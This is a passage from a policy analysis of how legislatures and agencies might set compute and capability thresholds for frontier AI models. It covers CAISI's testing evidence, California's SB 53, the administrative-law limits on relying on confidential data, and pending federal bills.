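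A legislature could also use compute as a first filter. Developers above a fairly low compute threshold would have to run a standard set of tests, and only those whose models exceeded a capability threshold would have the heavier duties. The developer of a harmless model would have to test it but would not need a full compliance program. This design would give CAISI's benchmarks a clear purpose, provided that the law specified the tasks, the budgets and the margin of error.

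A filter needs to be checked by testing models below its threshold, because nobody is required to test the models it misses. Suppose CAISI tested 30 models just below the threshold and none could carry out a particular dangerous attack. If those models were a fair sample, CAISI could be 95 percent confident that fewer than 10 percent of models in that range could do it. With only 10 models, that upper limit would rise to 26 percent. CAISI had results for just 35 models of all sizes when it fitted its combined scale, so it would need many more tests near the threshold before it could conclude that the filter is reliable.

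Simply lowering the threshold has a drawback too. Meta trained its largest Llama 3.1 model, released in 2024, on 15.6 trillion tokens with 405 billion parameters, using about 3.8 × 10^25 operations. A threshold of 3 × 10^25 would cover any new model trained with that much compute, including one no better than Llama 3.1. Whether that is acceptable depends on how burdensome the duties are. The lighter duties in SB 53 amount to little more than publishing a web page and reporting incidents.

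### What can go on the public record

Different kinds of evidence are open to very different degrees of scrutiny, and some can't appear in a public report at all.

| Evidence | Can a public report cite it? | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| CAISI's reports on open-weight models | Yes | Some test tasks are private |
| Scores for American models in those reports | Yes | Outsiders can't rerun tests with the filters off |
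| The two joint reports from 2024 | Yes | The models are out of date |
| Developers' reports under SB 53 | Yes | Developers write them and may redact parts |
| Incident reports to California | Only as anonymous totals | Readers can't link an incident to a model |
| CAISI's confidential evaluations | Only with permission to release them | The public descriptions don't say who can give it |
| The NSA's classified tests | No | Outsiders can't see the tasks or the threshold |

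California's SB 53 keeps some of the most relevant evidence from the public. It exempts incident reports, summaries of risks from internal use and whistleblower reports from the state's public records law. Officials may share incident and whistleblower reports with the Legislature or another state agency, so the Department of Technology might see details that it can't publish. When developers redact a public document, they must describe what they removed and why, as far as they safely can, and keep the full version for five years.

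GovAI's *Trust but Verify* (2026) explains that SB 53 is meant to help with an "evidence dilemma" in which acting too soon may lock in bad policies, while waiting may leave society exposed to serious risks. The law requires companies to disclose evidence and lets government bodies check their claims. CAISI would be a natural partner for those checks because it has tested many of the same companies' models, but its confidential agreements limit what it could share.

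A federal agency that wrote a threshold into a regulation would have a stricter duty to disclose than a legislature. The leading case is *Portland Cement Association v. Ruckelshaus*, which the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. decided in 1973. Cement makers had challenged the Environmental Protection Agency's air pollution limits for new plants. The agency had revealed the details of its supporting tests only after issuing the limits. The court sent the matter back to the agency, holding that an agency shouldn't base a rule on data that, to a critical degree, only the agency knows, because the public then can't comment properly.

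The same court applied the principle in 2008, in *American Radio Relay League v. FCC*. The Federal Communications Commission had relied on staff studies but blacked out passages when it released them, and the court ordered it to disclose those passages. Brett Kavanaugh, then a judge on that court, wrote separately that the doctrine had no basis in the text of the Administrative Procedure Act, the law that governs federal rulemaking. The Supreme Court could someday agree with him, but an agency writing a rule today has to plan for the doctrine.

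Suppose Congress told the Commerce Department to set a capability threshold by regulation, and the department chose a hacking score of 50 percent because CAISI's confidential tests showed a jump in real attack skills above that point. A developer could argue that it had no chance to challenge the critical evidence. The department could reduce that risk by publishing scores without company names, describing the tests in general terms, or rerunning the analysis on open-weight models. Its position would be much stronger if the public evidence was enough to justify the number and the confidential results only confirmed it.

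Classified evidence makes the same problem more acute. The NSA's threshold avoids the problem for now because the scheme is voluntary and the agencies did not adopt it through ordinary rulemaking. If a later law made the scheme mandatory, the government might rely on the Administrative Procedure Act's exemption for military and foreign affairs functions. A developer would probably argue that a rule for commercial software goes well beyond those functions.

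Legislatures have no comparable duty. In *FCC v. Beach Communications* (1993), the Supreme Court held that an ordinary economic law may rest on "rational speculation unsupported by evidence or empirical data". California could therefore lower its threshold to 5 × 10^25 after hearing confidential testimony, or without hearing any. Courts scrutinize laws that burden speech more closely, and a developer might challenge a duty to publish safety information on that ground. A public record of test results would help a state defend such a law.

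The Department of Technology only makes recommendations, so the rules for agency regulations don't apply to its report. But legislators and companies will want to know why the department proposes a particular number, and citing confidential information from CAISI would not persuade many of them.

### Federal bills that would change CAISI's role

Several proposals in Congress would require testing or give it a firmer legal basis, but they disagree about who should do it.

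| Proposal | Who would test or oversee testing | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Representative Obernolte's bill on CAISI | CAISI, with a basis in statute | Cleared a House committee in mid-2026 |
| Great American AI Act | Private auditors, licensed by CAISI | Discussion draft in July 2026 |
| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act | Department of Energy | Introduced in the Senate in September 2025 |

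Obernolte's Great American AI Act would strengthen CAISI's position but would not have it set a threshold. CAISI could require the auditors it licensed to use common tests and record training compute, which would produce the paired figures on test results and compute that are missing now. The Congressional Research Service still described the bill as a discussion draft in July 2026, so its terms may change before anyone introduces it.

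The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, written by Republican Senator Josh Hawley and Democratic Senator Richard Blumenthal, would require developers to take part in a Department of Energy testing program before releasing models trained with more than 10^26 operations. If Anthropic's account of its training is right, this compute threshold would have exempted most of the Claude models released in 2026. The bill would also bypass CAISI, though CAISI and the Energy Department could cooperate through the TRAINS taskforce, to which the department already belongs.

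None of these proposals appears to have become law by early December 2026. The current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, and sponsors will have to reintroduce any bill that hasn't passed by then.

Anthropic has circulated its own draft of a federal proposal. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, calls it a variation on the Frontier Act, another federal proposal, and objects to how much state law it would override. A similar law passed by Congress could replace the state thresholds altogether. SB 53 states that it doesn't apply where federal law preempts it.

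There is no public evidence that any legislature or agency has changed a threshold because of a CAISI result. California's review is the next opportunity for such a change, and CAISI could influence it even if the department never cites a CAISI score. If Congress or a federal agency used CAISI's evidence to write a new definition of a frontier model and left the state laws in place, the department would have to align its next recommendation with that definition as far as SB 53's purposes allowed.
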